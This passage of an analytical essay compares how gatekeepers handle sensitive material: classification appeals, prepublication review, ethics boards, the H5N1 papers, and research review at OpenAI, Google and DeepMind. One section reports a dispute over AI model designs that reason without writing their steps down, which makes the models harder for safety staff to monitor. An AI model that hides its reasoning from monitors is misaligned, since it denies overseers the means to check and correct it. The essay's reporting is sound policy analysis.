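Anyone can ask an agency to review a classified document for release. If the agency refuses, or doesn't answer in time, the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Its members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the National Security Council and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, so they are unlikely to be hostile to secrecy. The panel still overrules agencies most of the time, according to the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019) and later figures from the Information Security Oversight Office.

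| Period | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Kept secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2019 | 3,168 | 32% | 43% | 25% |
| Fiscal year 2018 | 145 | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| Fiscal year 2019 | 88 | 25% | 28% | 47% |
| Fiscal year 2024 | 33 | 61% | 18% | 21% |

The yearly figures vary widely because the panel decides so few cases. In 2024 it ruled on 14 appeals, and one of them, about military intelligence on Iraq during the 1991 Gulf War, accounted for 18 of the 33 documents.

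The panel sees only the documents that requesters choose to contest, so its rate doesn't show that three-quarters of American secrets are needless. If 10% of classified documents were needlessly secret, and requesters were 20 times as likely to appeal over one of those as over a document that deserves protection, 69% of the documents before the panel would be needlessly secret. The low rates that inspectors found in their samples and the panel's high rate could therefore both be right.

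Requesters seem to choose well which documents to appeal. LLRX's *Unlocking History* reports that a small group of researchers dominates the appeals. From 2015 to 2019, the three people who received the most decisions appealed 412 documents, and the panel released at least part of 363 of them, or 88%. Two of the three won at least partial release of more than 90% of their documents, and the third won it for 69%.

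Agencies also make a selection, with the opposite effect. Goitein and Shapiro report that when someone requests a review, the agency itself releases at least some of the records 92% of the time. The panel mostly sees what agencies still wanted to withhold, so the records it releases are ones that an agency thought it had the strongest case for withholding, or never looked at.

The passage of time also complicates the count. The documents that the panel released in full in 2024 included papers from the Kennedy Library about American involvement in Laos in 1961. The officials who classified them in 1961 may have been right, but their release 63 years later means that somebody should have reviewed them again much sooner.

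The panel can't do much of that work. It had about 1,200 appeals waiting at the end of fiscal year 2024, up from 221 in 2010, and at 14 decisions a year it would need more than 80 years to clear them. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026) announced that the panel would look for rulings that could settle many appeals together. More than half of the waiting appeals exist because an agency missed a deadline, and the panel may now send those back to the agency for a decision. The documents in those appeals have stayed secret without anyone making a final decision that they should. A company could block papers in the same way by leaving them in a reviewer's queue.

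Staff who can read classified documents could in principle challenge wrong classification decisions. Goitein and Shapiro counted 722 formal challenges in 2010, against nearly 77 million classification decisions. If only 10% of those decisions were wrong, there was about one challenge for every 10,000 mistakes. Staff gained nothing by challenging a decision, and often had to complain to the official who had made the decision or to one of that official's colleagues.

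They proposed making officials write a short explanation for each classification decision and having inspectors audit those who overclassify most. FAS's *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (2011), a reply to the proposal, welcomed the idea of a trial but doubted that written reasons would reduce secrecy, because an official who sincerely believes a document is dangerous can easily explain why.

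### Books by former intelligence staff

Former staff of American intelligence agencies must submit their books and articles for review before publication, usually for the rest of their lives. This review is probably the closest government equivalent to an AI company's hazard review, because in both cases a reviewer reads a finished manuscript by a known author and decides what to cut.

The penalties fall mainly on authors. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a book by Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had skipped prepublication review, although the government did not claim in that case that the book contained secrets. Five former officials challenged the review system in 2019, complaining of vague rules and long delays, and a federal appeals court ruled against them in 2021. The Defense Department had taken more than seven months to review a book on interrogation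 by one of the five, Mark Fallon, and then demanded more than a hundred cuts.

Reviewers can also disagree about the same text. *The Black Banners* (2011) is former FBI agent Ali Soufan's account of questioning al-Qaeda suspects. The FBI cleared the manuscript, but the CIA demanded extensive cuts, including the words "I" and "me" in an account of an interrogation. In 2020, after a lawsuit, his publisher released an edition that restored most of the missing text. The only obvious change since 2011 was that the CIA had become less willing to defend the cuts.

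In 2012 the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA had opened an internal inquiry into whether its reviewers were easier on authors who defended harsh interrogation than on those who criticised it. Outsiders still have to judge the system mostly by cases like Soufan's, which come from authors with the time and money to fight, and don't see the needless cuts that other authors quietly accept.

Reviewers can also suffer for clearing a book. In 2020 Ellen Knight, a career official at the White House, spent about four months negotiating changes to a memoir by John Bolton, President Trump's former national security adviser, and concluded that it no longer contained classified information. A political appointee then reviewed the book again and said it still did. According to a letter her lawyer sent to the court, White House lawyers pressed Knight to sign a statement supporting a lawsuit against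 Bolton. She refused, and soon afterwards she lost her post. A judge declined to block the book's publication because copies had already spread, and the government later dropped the case.

Knight was experienced, and the National Archives had listed her a few months earlier as the National Security Council's member of the appeals panel. If her account is accurate, her superiors punished her for a decision that embarrassed them, whether or not it endangered anyone. Other reviewers who saw this would have learned to be slow with any manuscript that powerful people dislike.

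### A fake study and three ethics boards

In the United States, an ethics board, officially called an institutional review board, must approve most medical research on people before it begins. Many boards belong to universities or hospitals, but some are private companies that charge for each review. For the Government Accountability Office's *Human Subjects Research* (2009), investigators invented companies, forged documents and made up a medical device to test whether the system would catch the deception.

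GAO investigators asked three private boards to approve a fictitious trial of a gel that surgeons would pour into a woman's abdomen after an operation. Reynolds (2009), in *Human research subjects protection*, writes that GAO based the trial on a real proposal that had failed a review some years earlier. The gel resembled some of the FDA's examples of devices with significant risk. The investigators also falsely claimed that the FDA had already cleared it for sale.

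Two of the boards rejected the trial because they thought it unsafe. The third, Coast, approved it. Coast's records described the gel as "probably very safe", and the board had not checked the claim about the FDA. With this approval, GAO could have started testing on people.

GAO also set up an ethics board that existed only on paper and on a website, and advertised its services. Real companies sent it research plans to review. In another test, GAO invented a device company and obtained for it, from the Department of Health and Human Services, the formal assurance that an organisation needs before it can do federally funded research on people.

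| Test | What GAO submitted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Private board 1 (Coast) | Trial of an invented surgical gel | Approved |
| Private boards 2 and 3 | The same trial | Both rejected it on safety grounds |
| Invented ethics board | Advertisements and a website | Real companies sent research plans |
| Invented device company | Application for a federal assurance | The department approved it |

Three boards are too few to estimate how common rubber-stamping is, since a result of one in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to about 91%. In The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*, Adil Shamoo, a biochemist at the University of Maryland, reasoned that if 10% of the country's roughly 10,000 boards were bad, a million research subjects would be at risk, but the 10% was a supposition. GAO also chose private boards, which need customers. A university board might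 have behaved differently, because its members' colleagues would have to live with a death.

The test is also an imperfect measure of judgement. Coast believed a forged statement about the FDA, and even a careful board can make that mistake if it trusts its applicants. But the other two boards received the same forgery and still noticed that the gel was dangerous.

Coast closed within about a month of a public hearing at which members of Congress attacked it. Without GAO's trick, nobody would have discovered the mistake until patients were hurt, and perhaps not even then, since patients in trials are often ill and doctors may blame the illness for the harm.

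### One harmless study and 43 boards

Ethics boards can be strict as well. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes how the boards of 43 hospitals and clinics for American military veterans handled the same study, which only observed how clinics treated high blood pressure. One board exempted it from review, 10 gave it a quick review, 31 insisted on a full one, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took 52 to 798 days, with a median of 286, and the paperwork used about 4,680 hours of staff time.

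Forty-three ethics boards reviewed the same study plan under the same federal rules, so differences in the research can't explain their different verdicts. Twelve boards asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them. Fear of blame could explain some of the strictness, but so could habit or confusion about the rules.

The study cannot show how these boards would have treated a dangerous trial. Abbott and Grady (2011) reviewed the published research on ethics boards and found plenty of evidence on how boards vary and what they cost, but almost none on whether they protect people. GAO's test provides a little evidence on that question.

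Delays hurt researchers, who often complain about them, and their complaints have had some effect. Since 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, has generally required studies at several American sites to use a single ethics board. This removes duplicate reviews, but also the chance that one board will notice what another missed.

Patients rarely complain about delayed research, just as they rarely complained about the drug lag, but in one Michigan case someone objected publicly on their behalf. Doctors led by Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins had used a short checklist to cut bloodstream infections sharply in intensive care units there. After a complaint, federal officials ruled in 2007 that the project was research on people and should have gone through full ethical review, and the hospitals stopped collecting data. The surgeon Atul Gawande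 criticised the ruling in the *New York Times* that December, and in February 2008 the officials said the work could go on.

The officials had reason to be nervous. In 2001, after a healthy volunteer named Ellen Roche died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins, the same federal office suspended almost all of the university's federally funded research on people for several days. A board that remembered this might well demand more paperwork from everyone, including researchers who planned only to count infections.

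### What biology journals turn away

A paper that shows how a virus evades a vaccine is dual-use, since it could help both vaccine makers and attackers. In 2003, editors of leading journals agreed that they might sometimes have to change or reject a paper whose potential harm outweighed its benefit.

Journals have hardly ever refused a biology paper on security grounds. Van Aken and Hunger (2009), in *Biosecurity Policies at International Life Science Journals*, surveyed 28 major journals and found that few had a formal procedure for dual-use papers. Editors who had kept count had flagged a few dozen out of tens of thousands of biology manuscripts and had refused none on security grounds. Resnik, Barner and Dinse (2011) surveyed a wider range of journals and found that fewer than one in ten had a written policy on dual-use research.

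These numbers could mean that dangerous papers are very rare, that editors don't recognise them, or that authors with worrying results don't submit them. Nobody has sent journals a set of planted dangerous papers, as GAO did with its trial, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right. Editors also have a reason not to refuse a dangerous paper, because the author can take it to another journal. The first editor may then lose the paper to a rival without making anyone safer.

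Journals occasionally compromise between publishing a paper in full and refusing it. In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin. The researchers left out the genetic sequence because no antitoxin was known to work against it. Later tests found that an existing antitoxin worked, and the sequence became public. The researchers had been too pessimistic about the danger, but withholding the sequence did little harm because other scientists could test the reason for it.

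### The H5N1 papers

The biggest dispute over publishing biology research concerned H5N1 bird flu, which rarely infects people but has killed about half of those with confirmed infections. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, found genetic changes that let versions of the virus pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

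The US government asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts set up after the 2001 anthrax attacks. In December 2011 the board announced a unanimous recommendation that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the methods and mutations that would let someone repeat the work. It had never asked for cuts before, and in 2005 it had supported publishing the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic virus.

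The government then looked for a way to give the missing details to the scientists and health officials who needed them. It couldn't find one quickly, partly because of export control and freedom of information laws, so the choice was between publishing everything and publishing almost nothing useful. In February 2012 flu experts and officials at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. Fouchier had already described some of his results at a conference.

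At the end of March the board read revised versions and changed its mind. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

People who think the board was right to reverse itself can point to new information. The revised papers made it clearer that ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died of it, and the board had learned more about how knowing the mutations could help officials watch for dangerous strains in birds.

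Michael Osterholm, a board member, gave a less flattering account in a letter to the NIH, complaining that the agency had arranged the March meeting to produce the result it wanted, with speakers who favoured publication and no experts who could have argued against it. The NIH had paid for the research and would have been embarrassed by a ruling against it. Both accounts may be partly true, since the evidence could have been real but presented selectively.

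It is still unclear who was right. Nobody has reported an attack that used either paper, but such an attack would probably be rare even if publication had made one much more likely. Nor has anyone shown that an outbreak was caught because of the mutations the papers described, and it would be hard to prove that an official had acted on them.

### American rules and penalties in 2026

American rules control dual-use biology mostly through funding and do much less to restrict publication. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the government's normal way to restrict basic research is to classify it. An editor who publishes an unclassified paper that later helps a terrorist has usually broken no law, though export control laws can apply in some cases.

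A federal policy of May 2024, which took effect in May 2025, requires institutions with federal research money to identify proposed work on listed pathogens and toxins that could, for example, make a disease spread more easily or defeat a treatment. The institution and the funding agency then weigh the risks and benefits and agree on safeguards, which can include a plan for communicating the results. Work that could create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic needs a further review at the federal department level.

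The same week, President Trump signed an executive order against what it called dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful in certain ways. The order paused federal funding for such work until a new policy was ready and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 rules. That deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy.

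Under the order, a scientist who breaks the rules can lose current federal funding at once and be ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years. The government may treat the scientist's violation as the employer's, so a university could lose its federal funding over one laboratory. Institutions must also certify that they comply, and a false certification can lead to a lawsuit for fraud.

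The order has no penalty for stopping harmless work. In the summer of 2025 the NIH told researchers to pause dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis, which many scientists thought posed no unusual danger. Under these rules, a university could lose all its federal biology funding by allowing the wrong experiment, but only one grant by forbidding a good one. Some caution is reasonable when the possible harm is a pandemic, but the penalty depends more on the university's budget than on the danger of the experiment.

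### Who complains and who gets punished

The gatekeepers in this section make different mistakes, and the pattern roughly follows the complaints and penalties that they face.

| Gatekeeper | Who complains | Who gets punished | Mistake that the records mostly show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials who classify documents | A few expert requesters, often decades later | People who let secrets out | Needless secrecy |
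| Reviewers of former staff's books | Authors, sometimes in court | Authors who skip review, and occasionally a reviewer who clears a book | Long delays and inconsistent cuts |
| Ethics boards | Researchers, about delay | Institutions, after a visible death or an undercover test | Slow review of harmless studies, with some approval of dangerous ones |
| Biology journals | Hardly anyone | Hardly anyone | Unknown, since editors refuse almost nothing |
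| Funders and universities under the 2025 order | Scientists whose work stops | Scientists and their universities | Probably needless pauses, on one year's evidence |

Penalties alone don't explain all of this. Coast's owners faced ruin if a trial killed someone, and its board still approved GAO's gel. One difference between Coast and a secrecy officer is that Coast's applicants could go elsewhere. A company that dislikes a private board's decisions can take its trials and fees to another board, and an author can try another journal, so these reviewers have a reason to be agreeable. A former CIA officer has no other agency to ask, and a historian who wants a secret file can only wait for the appeals panel, so the officials reviewing their requests lose little by saying no.

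These few cases also differ in many other ways, including how dangerous the material is, so comparing them suggests an explanation but doesn't test it. The explanation does fit the record of drug approval in the United States, where companies couldn't sell a medicine without the FDA's approval and had to put up with its delays.

A hazard reviewer at an AI company works under both conditions. Researchers whose contracts forbid them to publish without permission can't take a paper to another reviewer, just as a former CIA officer can't. But the company chooses the reviewer and can replace her, as Coast's customers could replace Coast, so an executive who wants a paper published has a power over her that its authors lack.

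## Case reports from AI organisations

Most of what outsiders know about how executives at AI companies use their power over publication comes from journalists, who rely on current and former staff, internal messages and recordings. In the best-known cases, a company withheld or softened research to avoid endangering the public, damaging its own reputation or helping competitors. Companies did not always admit to the last two reasons.

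### GPT-2, withheld as dangerous

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue any opening line with unusually fluent text. The company published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full version, saying people might use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

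Researchers criticised OpenAI at once. Some called the announcement a publicity stunt, because newspapers ran stories about an AI too dangerous to release. Others complained that academics couldn't check the company's claims or study defences against the model. Gatekeepers are therefore sometimes blamed for a block, but the critics knew about this one only because OpenAI had announced it and shown samples of the text. They couldn't have criticised a company for rejecting a paper quietly, because they wouldn't have known about it.

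The charge of hype also had little to do with what the public loses when research is blocked needlessly. If the charge was fair, a company can benefit from withholding research, because announcing a dangerous discovery also advertises its skill. A reviewer at such a company might block too much even without fearing blame.

It is uncertain whether the delay did any good. In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University published their own model of the same size, built by following OpenAI's paper, so from then on anyone could have a rough equivalent. OpenAI had used the intervening months to study how well people and software could recognise machine-written text. Nobody reported a wave of abuse after the full release, but this is only weak evidence that the delay was unnecessary, because spammers don't disclose which model they use.

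### Google's "sensitive topics" review

Google tightened its research reviews in June 2020, according to staff who spoke to Reuters. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) carries the Reuters investigation, which drew on internal webpages, correspondence and interviews. Google already checked papers for trade secrets. Under the new procedure, it also asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain topics.

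The list covered dozens of topics, including face analysis, location data, China, Israel, the oil industry, insurance, religion and bias in Google's own services. Research on face analysis or location data could plausibly help someone harm others, but it is hard to see what hazard a paper on insurance would present. All of the topics could cause trouble for Google. According to one internal page, seemingly inoffensive projects increasingly raised "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

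Reuters found at least three papers that company reviewers had asked authors to soften. One was about recommendation systems, such as the one that chooses YouTube videos. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone" but added that they need not hide the real challenges. The draft had raised concerns that these systems promote disinformation and political polarisation. The published version instead said they can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content.

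The second paper was about AI that understands a foreign language. According to one source, reviewers asked its authors to soften a reference to mistakes by Google Translate. The published paper still said that the authors had used Google Translate and, in a separate sentence, that they had reviewed and fixed inaccurate translations. An attentive reader could infer that Google Translate had made the mistakes.

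The third was *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, which showed that a language model can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter book. One Google employee said the researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails.

ARY News' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*, a Reuters report from February 2021, describes the edits in more detail. Nicholas Carlini, one of the paper's authors, wrote to hundreds of colleagues to complain about "deeply insidious" changes by company lawyers. He said the lawyers had replaced "concerns" with "considerations" and "dangers" with "risks". They also required the authors to delete the words "breach" and "sensitive", references to Google technology, and the finding that AI leaked copyrighted content.

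Google declined to comment on the first Reuters report. Asked about Carlini's email, it denied that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone. It said it had no objection to the paper's topics but had edited the text thoroughly because some legal terms were used inaccurately.

| Paper | Reported change | Did it remove danger to the public? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation systems | Authors dropped warnings about disinformation and polarisation, and all mention of Google products | No, and readers lost a warning |
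| Foreign-language AI | Authors softened a reference to errors by Google Translate | No |
| Extracting training data | Milder words, no mention of Google technology, no copyright finding | Hardly any, since the method stayed in |

The paper on training data is the most revealing of the three because it is the only one with an obvious hazard. It describes a way of getting private data out of a language model, which a criminal could use. Google published it, which may well have been the right decision, because developers needed to know about the method to protect their users. Deleting references to Google technology might have prevented a few attacks on the company's products, but anyone could still have tried the method on them. If the reviewers did weigh the danger, the edits that Carlini described show no sign of it.

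Google's explanation is partly convincing, because "breach" has a legal meaning and someone suing the company could quote its own paper in court as an admission. But avoiding inaccurate legal terms doesn't explain why lawyers would replace "concerns" with "considerations". A lawsuit would also hurt Google, not the public, and people whose data had leaked might welcome the admission.

At about the same time, Google was in a public dispute with Timnit Gebru, who led an AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell. Gebru had questioned an order not to publish a paper arguing that AI that mimics speech could disadvantage marginalised groups. She says Google then fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, the senior vice president for research, said the paper dwelt on potential harms without discussing efforts to address them. A scientific reviewer might make the same objection,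 but would normally ask for that discussion to be added. Reuters couldn't establish whether the paper had been through the "sensitive topics" process.

Dean also said that Google's researchers had worked on more than 1,000 projects in the past year and published more than 200 papers on developing AI responsibly. The three softened papers are at most 1.5% of the responsible-AI papers and 0.3% of the projects. The true share of affected work could be much higher, because reporters probably didn't hear about every edit. Google also asked researchers to consult its lawyers before they began, and any project they abandoned after doing so would not be counted among the softened papers.

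In February 2021, Dean told a staff meeting that the review "is and was confusing" and that he had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Maggie Johnson, the research unit's chief operating officer, said that teams were trying out a questionnaire to assess the risks of projects. She promised to introduce it by the end of June and said that most papers wouldn't need extra vetting. But Carlini had complained that lawyers were changing what scientists wrote, and even with a clear questionnaire, papers could still go to the same lawyers.

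### Lawyers and communications staff as reviewers

Lawyers can notice problems that scientists miss, such as a breach of privacy law, and communications staff can notice sentences that readers will misunderstand. The trouble comes when either group decides what a paper may contain, because executives blame them when a newspaper quotes an embarrassing sentence but not when a useful warning never appears.

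A communications reviewer faces a different blame asymmetry from Ruth, the blame-averse reviewer in the theoretical models. Ruth expects blame when a paper does harm, so she at least blocks the papers most likely to be harmful. A communications reviewer expects blame when a paper makes the company look bad, which a safe paper can also do.

Suppose one paper in ten at the 200-paper laboratory criticises the company's products, with the same proportion in every risk group. A reviewer who thinks only about reputation blocks those 20 papers and publishes the rest. She blocks 19 papers that were worth publishing and clears 9 of the 10 riskiest. The total value is about 128, compared with 142.5 for Ruth or for Tom, who approves everything, and 162.5 for the best possible decisions. Anyone who hadn't read the papers would think she was vigilant because she blocked 10% of them.

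### OpenAI's economists

In December 2025, WIRED reported a similar dispute over economic research at OpenAI. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, had left that September. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other team member also left. Anonymous insiders told WIRED that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on job losses and preferred positive findings, such as a report that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

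OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024, and that the team helped the public understand both the benefits and the disruption of AI. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that Chatterji answers to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who became known in politics for damage control. The economists therefore work under an executive whose concern is the company's public standing, though this doesn't show that Lehane stopped a paper.

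Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, addressed the complaint in an internal message. He wrote that the company shouldn't avoid hard subjects, but that as the leading actor in AI it was expected to "take agency for the outcomes". This amounts to an argument about blame. When OpenAI's economist finds that AI destroys jobs, readers take it as an admission rather than the ordinary finding it would be from a university economist, and they ask what the company will do about it.

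A forecast of job losses doesn't help anyone carry out an attack, so hazard reviewers have no reason to withhold it, though someone could argue that frightening forecasts cause harmful panic. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate large amounts of office work, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused the company of fear-mongering to win favourable regulation. Publishing bad news can therefore draw public criticism, which makes OpenAI's reported caution easier to understand.

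The evidence about OpenAI is weaker than the evidence about Google. Someone read Reuters the correspondence in which a Google manager asked for a positive tone, and Reuters reporters saw Carlini's email. But neither eWeek nor Gizmodo names a finished economics paper that OpenAI stopped. Cunningham's message shows that he thought the team had lost its independence, but not which findings the public missed.

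Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, made a milder complaint under his own name when he left in October 2024. He wrote that the company had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed its publications from different angles, that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about. This could happen even if no reviewer was trying to hide anything, as in the earlier example of five well-meaning reviewers who each had a veto.

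### DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper relied on seven current and former scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy meant to protect the company's lead. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) adds, quoting the newspaper, that DeepMind now held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and that researchers often had to convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing.

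One researcher could no longer imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer papers for general use. The transformer is a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and companies including OpenAI have since built their language models on it. Publishing it may have been an expensive mistake for Google, but the paper was one of the most useful in the field's history for everyone else.

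According to a summary on joshuaberkowitz.us, a personal blog, DeepMind replied that researchers learned early under the new rules which work they could publish, which avoided wasted effort, and that the company still published hundreds of papers a year. Both accounts could be true, because a laboratory can publish that many papers while withholding the few that rivals would most like to read.

An embargo of this kind is a mild form of blocking. In the earlier example, a harmless paper lost 10% of its value over a year, so a six-month delay would reduce its value to the public by about 5%. The real loss may be larger in a field that moves so quickly, but the paper is still published without anyone having to reopen the decision. The delay protects the public only if developers happen to use the time to prepare for misuse.

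DeepMind may have done more damage with the papers it reportedly withheld for other reasons. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers told the newspaper that these included work showing Google's models performing worse and work highlighting weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Hiding a poor result protects Google's reputation and leaves customers worse informed.

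The work on OpenAI's weaknesses is harder to judge, because publishing it could help attackers. A manager might also stop such a paper for fear that it would look spiteful, or that OpenAI would publish DeepMind's weaknesses in return. Computer security researchers usually tell the affected company privately and publish after it has had time to fix the fault. If DeepMind withheld the paper without telling OpenAI, OpenAI's users would stay exposed to anyone who found the same weakness.

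Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs Iris.ai, a Norwegian company that develops AI for scientists, warned that DeepMind's rules would slow progress. She doubted that DeepMind would now release projects as important as AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, so readily. Her company benefits from open research, and a rule about strategic generative AI might not apply to a tool for biologists, so she was guessing how far the new habits would spread.

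In 2023, DeepMind described a committee with a different purpose. Its machine-learning researchers, ethicists, safety and security experts, engineers and policy staff discussed how to increase the benefits of projects and which ones needed outside advice (The Next Web, 2023). People with those jobs are well placed to look for danger but have no special knowledge of which papers would help a competitor, so the commercial vetting was probably a separate process.

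The stricter regime seems to have lasted into 2026, although the length of the embargo may have changed. Fortune (2026) reported in August on DeepMind's staff losses, using data from a firm called Zeki. Zeki's researchers noted that the losses coincided with the tighter rules and thought the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who want to do research. Of those who left in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Freedom to publish can't have been the only attraction, since former OpenAI staff complain about that company's limits on publishing. Even so, scientists who can easily find another job can penalise an employer for a needless block by leaving, whereas patients in the drug lag had no similar power.

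### Penalties for telling outsiders

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a *Wall Street Journal* report, gives both sides. The researchers had argued internally against new model designs that would do more reasoning without writing it down. Current models write out many of their steps, which safety staff read to check what a model is doing.

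On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. A week later, the company fired them.

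| Point in dispute | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for dismissal | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, and it did not fire them for raising concerns | They never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled |
| Messages on Signal | The company had not approved the app, but its use wasn't the only reason | Leaders cited the disappearing messages, which Korbak calls basic security practice |
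| Contact with Greenblatt | Investigators named him as the suspected leaker | Balesni had permission to discuss a proposal with him and removed company secrets first |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | The company had no problem with the access itself | She was told this was the reason, although she had asked to lose the access and reported opening one email by mistake |

All three deny ever sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information.

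This bears on what OpenAI's staff expect to happen if they let information out, although it didn't involve a paper or a reviewer. The design of a new model is a trade secret. It may also be an information hazard, because other companies might copy a technique that makes models harder to monitor. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called The Information's story confused but said that he too worried about an industry-wide race of that kind. But keeping a dangerous design secret also prevents outsiders from objecting to it.

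If OpenAI's account is right, it punishes people for going around its approved channels, and a reviewer who clears a paper in the normal way has nothing to fear. If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished them for contacts that had been an accepted part of their work. Colleagues who can't tell which account is true have good reason to assume the worse one, and a dismissal without written reasons makes it harder to tell.

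Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes a letter in which the three wrote that the "very public manner" of the company's statements could have a chilling effect. The three are hardly neutral witnesses, and Wang said that OpenAI's leaders claimed to agree strongly with the letter. But fear would be a natural response to what happened. The case includes no comparable penalty for keeping too much secret.

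Contracts can have a similar effect on staff who leave. In October 2026 Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had just quit DeepMind over Google's military work, published a clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He said it permanently barred him from criticising the company. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that other British staff then found the same clause in their contracts, and that dozens joined an internal discussion about it.

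A Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. A few days later, a spokesperson said that the company had stopped extending it past the end of employment for new hires, but existing contracts did not change. British law overrides such clauses when a worker discloses certain wrongdoing, such as a crime or a danger to health and safety. That exception would probably not protect a former researcher who complained that DeepMind had needlessly blocked an ordinary paper.

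### Who talks to reporters

Reporters, like the supervisors Prendergast describes, hear mainly from people with a grievance. An author whose dangerous paper was approved has no reason to complain, so news reports will include many more needless blocks than careless approvals, however often reviewers make each mistake.

Suppose a company reviews 1,000 papers a year, needlessly blocks or cuts 20, and carelessly approves 20 dangerous ones. If one aggrieved author in ten talks to a reporter, the public will hear of two needless blocks or cuts and no careless approvals. The public would hear the same if the company had carelessly approved 200 dangerous papers, so news reports can't show which mistake is more common.

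Blocks on grounds of danger are probably under-reported too. A researcher who accepts that her result is dangerous has good reason not to describe it to a newspaper, and one who disagrees may still hesitate. The company can't easily defend such a block in public either, since a full defence would reveal the hazard. Disputes over papers blocked for embarrassment or competitive reasons are much easier to report, because the researchers usually think the public should have the information.

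Many authors keep quiet, so the reported cases are only a minimum, even for needless blocks. The reports are most useful as evidence of how interventions happen, especially where reporters saw the messages, as they did with Carlini's email.

### What NeurIPS has counted

Academic conferences publish figures that don't depend on who complains. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS began an ethics review in 2020. Technical reviewers can flag a paper that worries them, and ethics reviewers then examine it and advise the organisers. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford cited this process as a reason for starting their own reviews.

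Computational Complexity (2021), a blog on theoretical computer science, quotes the organisers' account of the first year. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) covers the second year. The later totals come from NeurIPS (2023, 2024, 2025).

| Year | Submissions | Papers flagged | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | 13, counting only papers with strong technical reviews | 4 |
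| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 (2.9%), plus 10 in a separate track for datasets | 1, plus 1 datasets paper partly on these grounds |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 (4.4%); the organisers first reported 500 | Ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for 4 datasets papers |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 (3.8%) | Not given |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 (5.5%) | Not given |
| 2025 | 21,575 | Not given | Not given |

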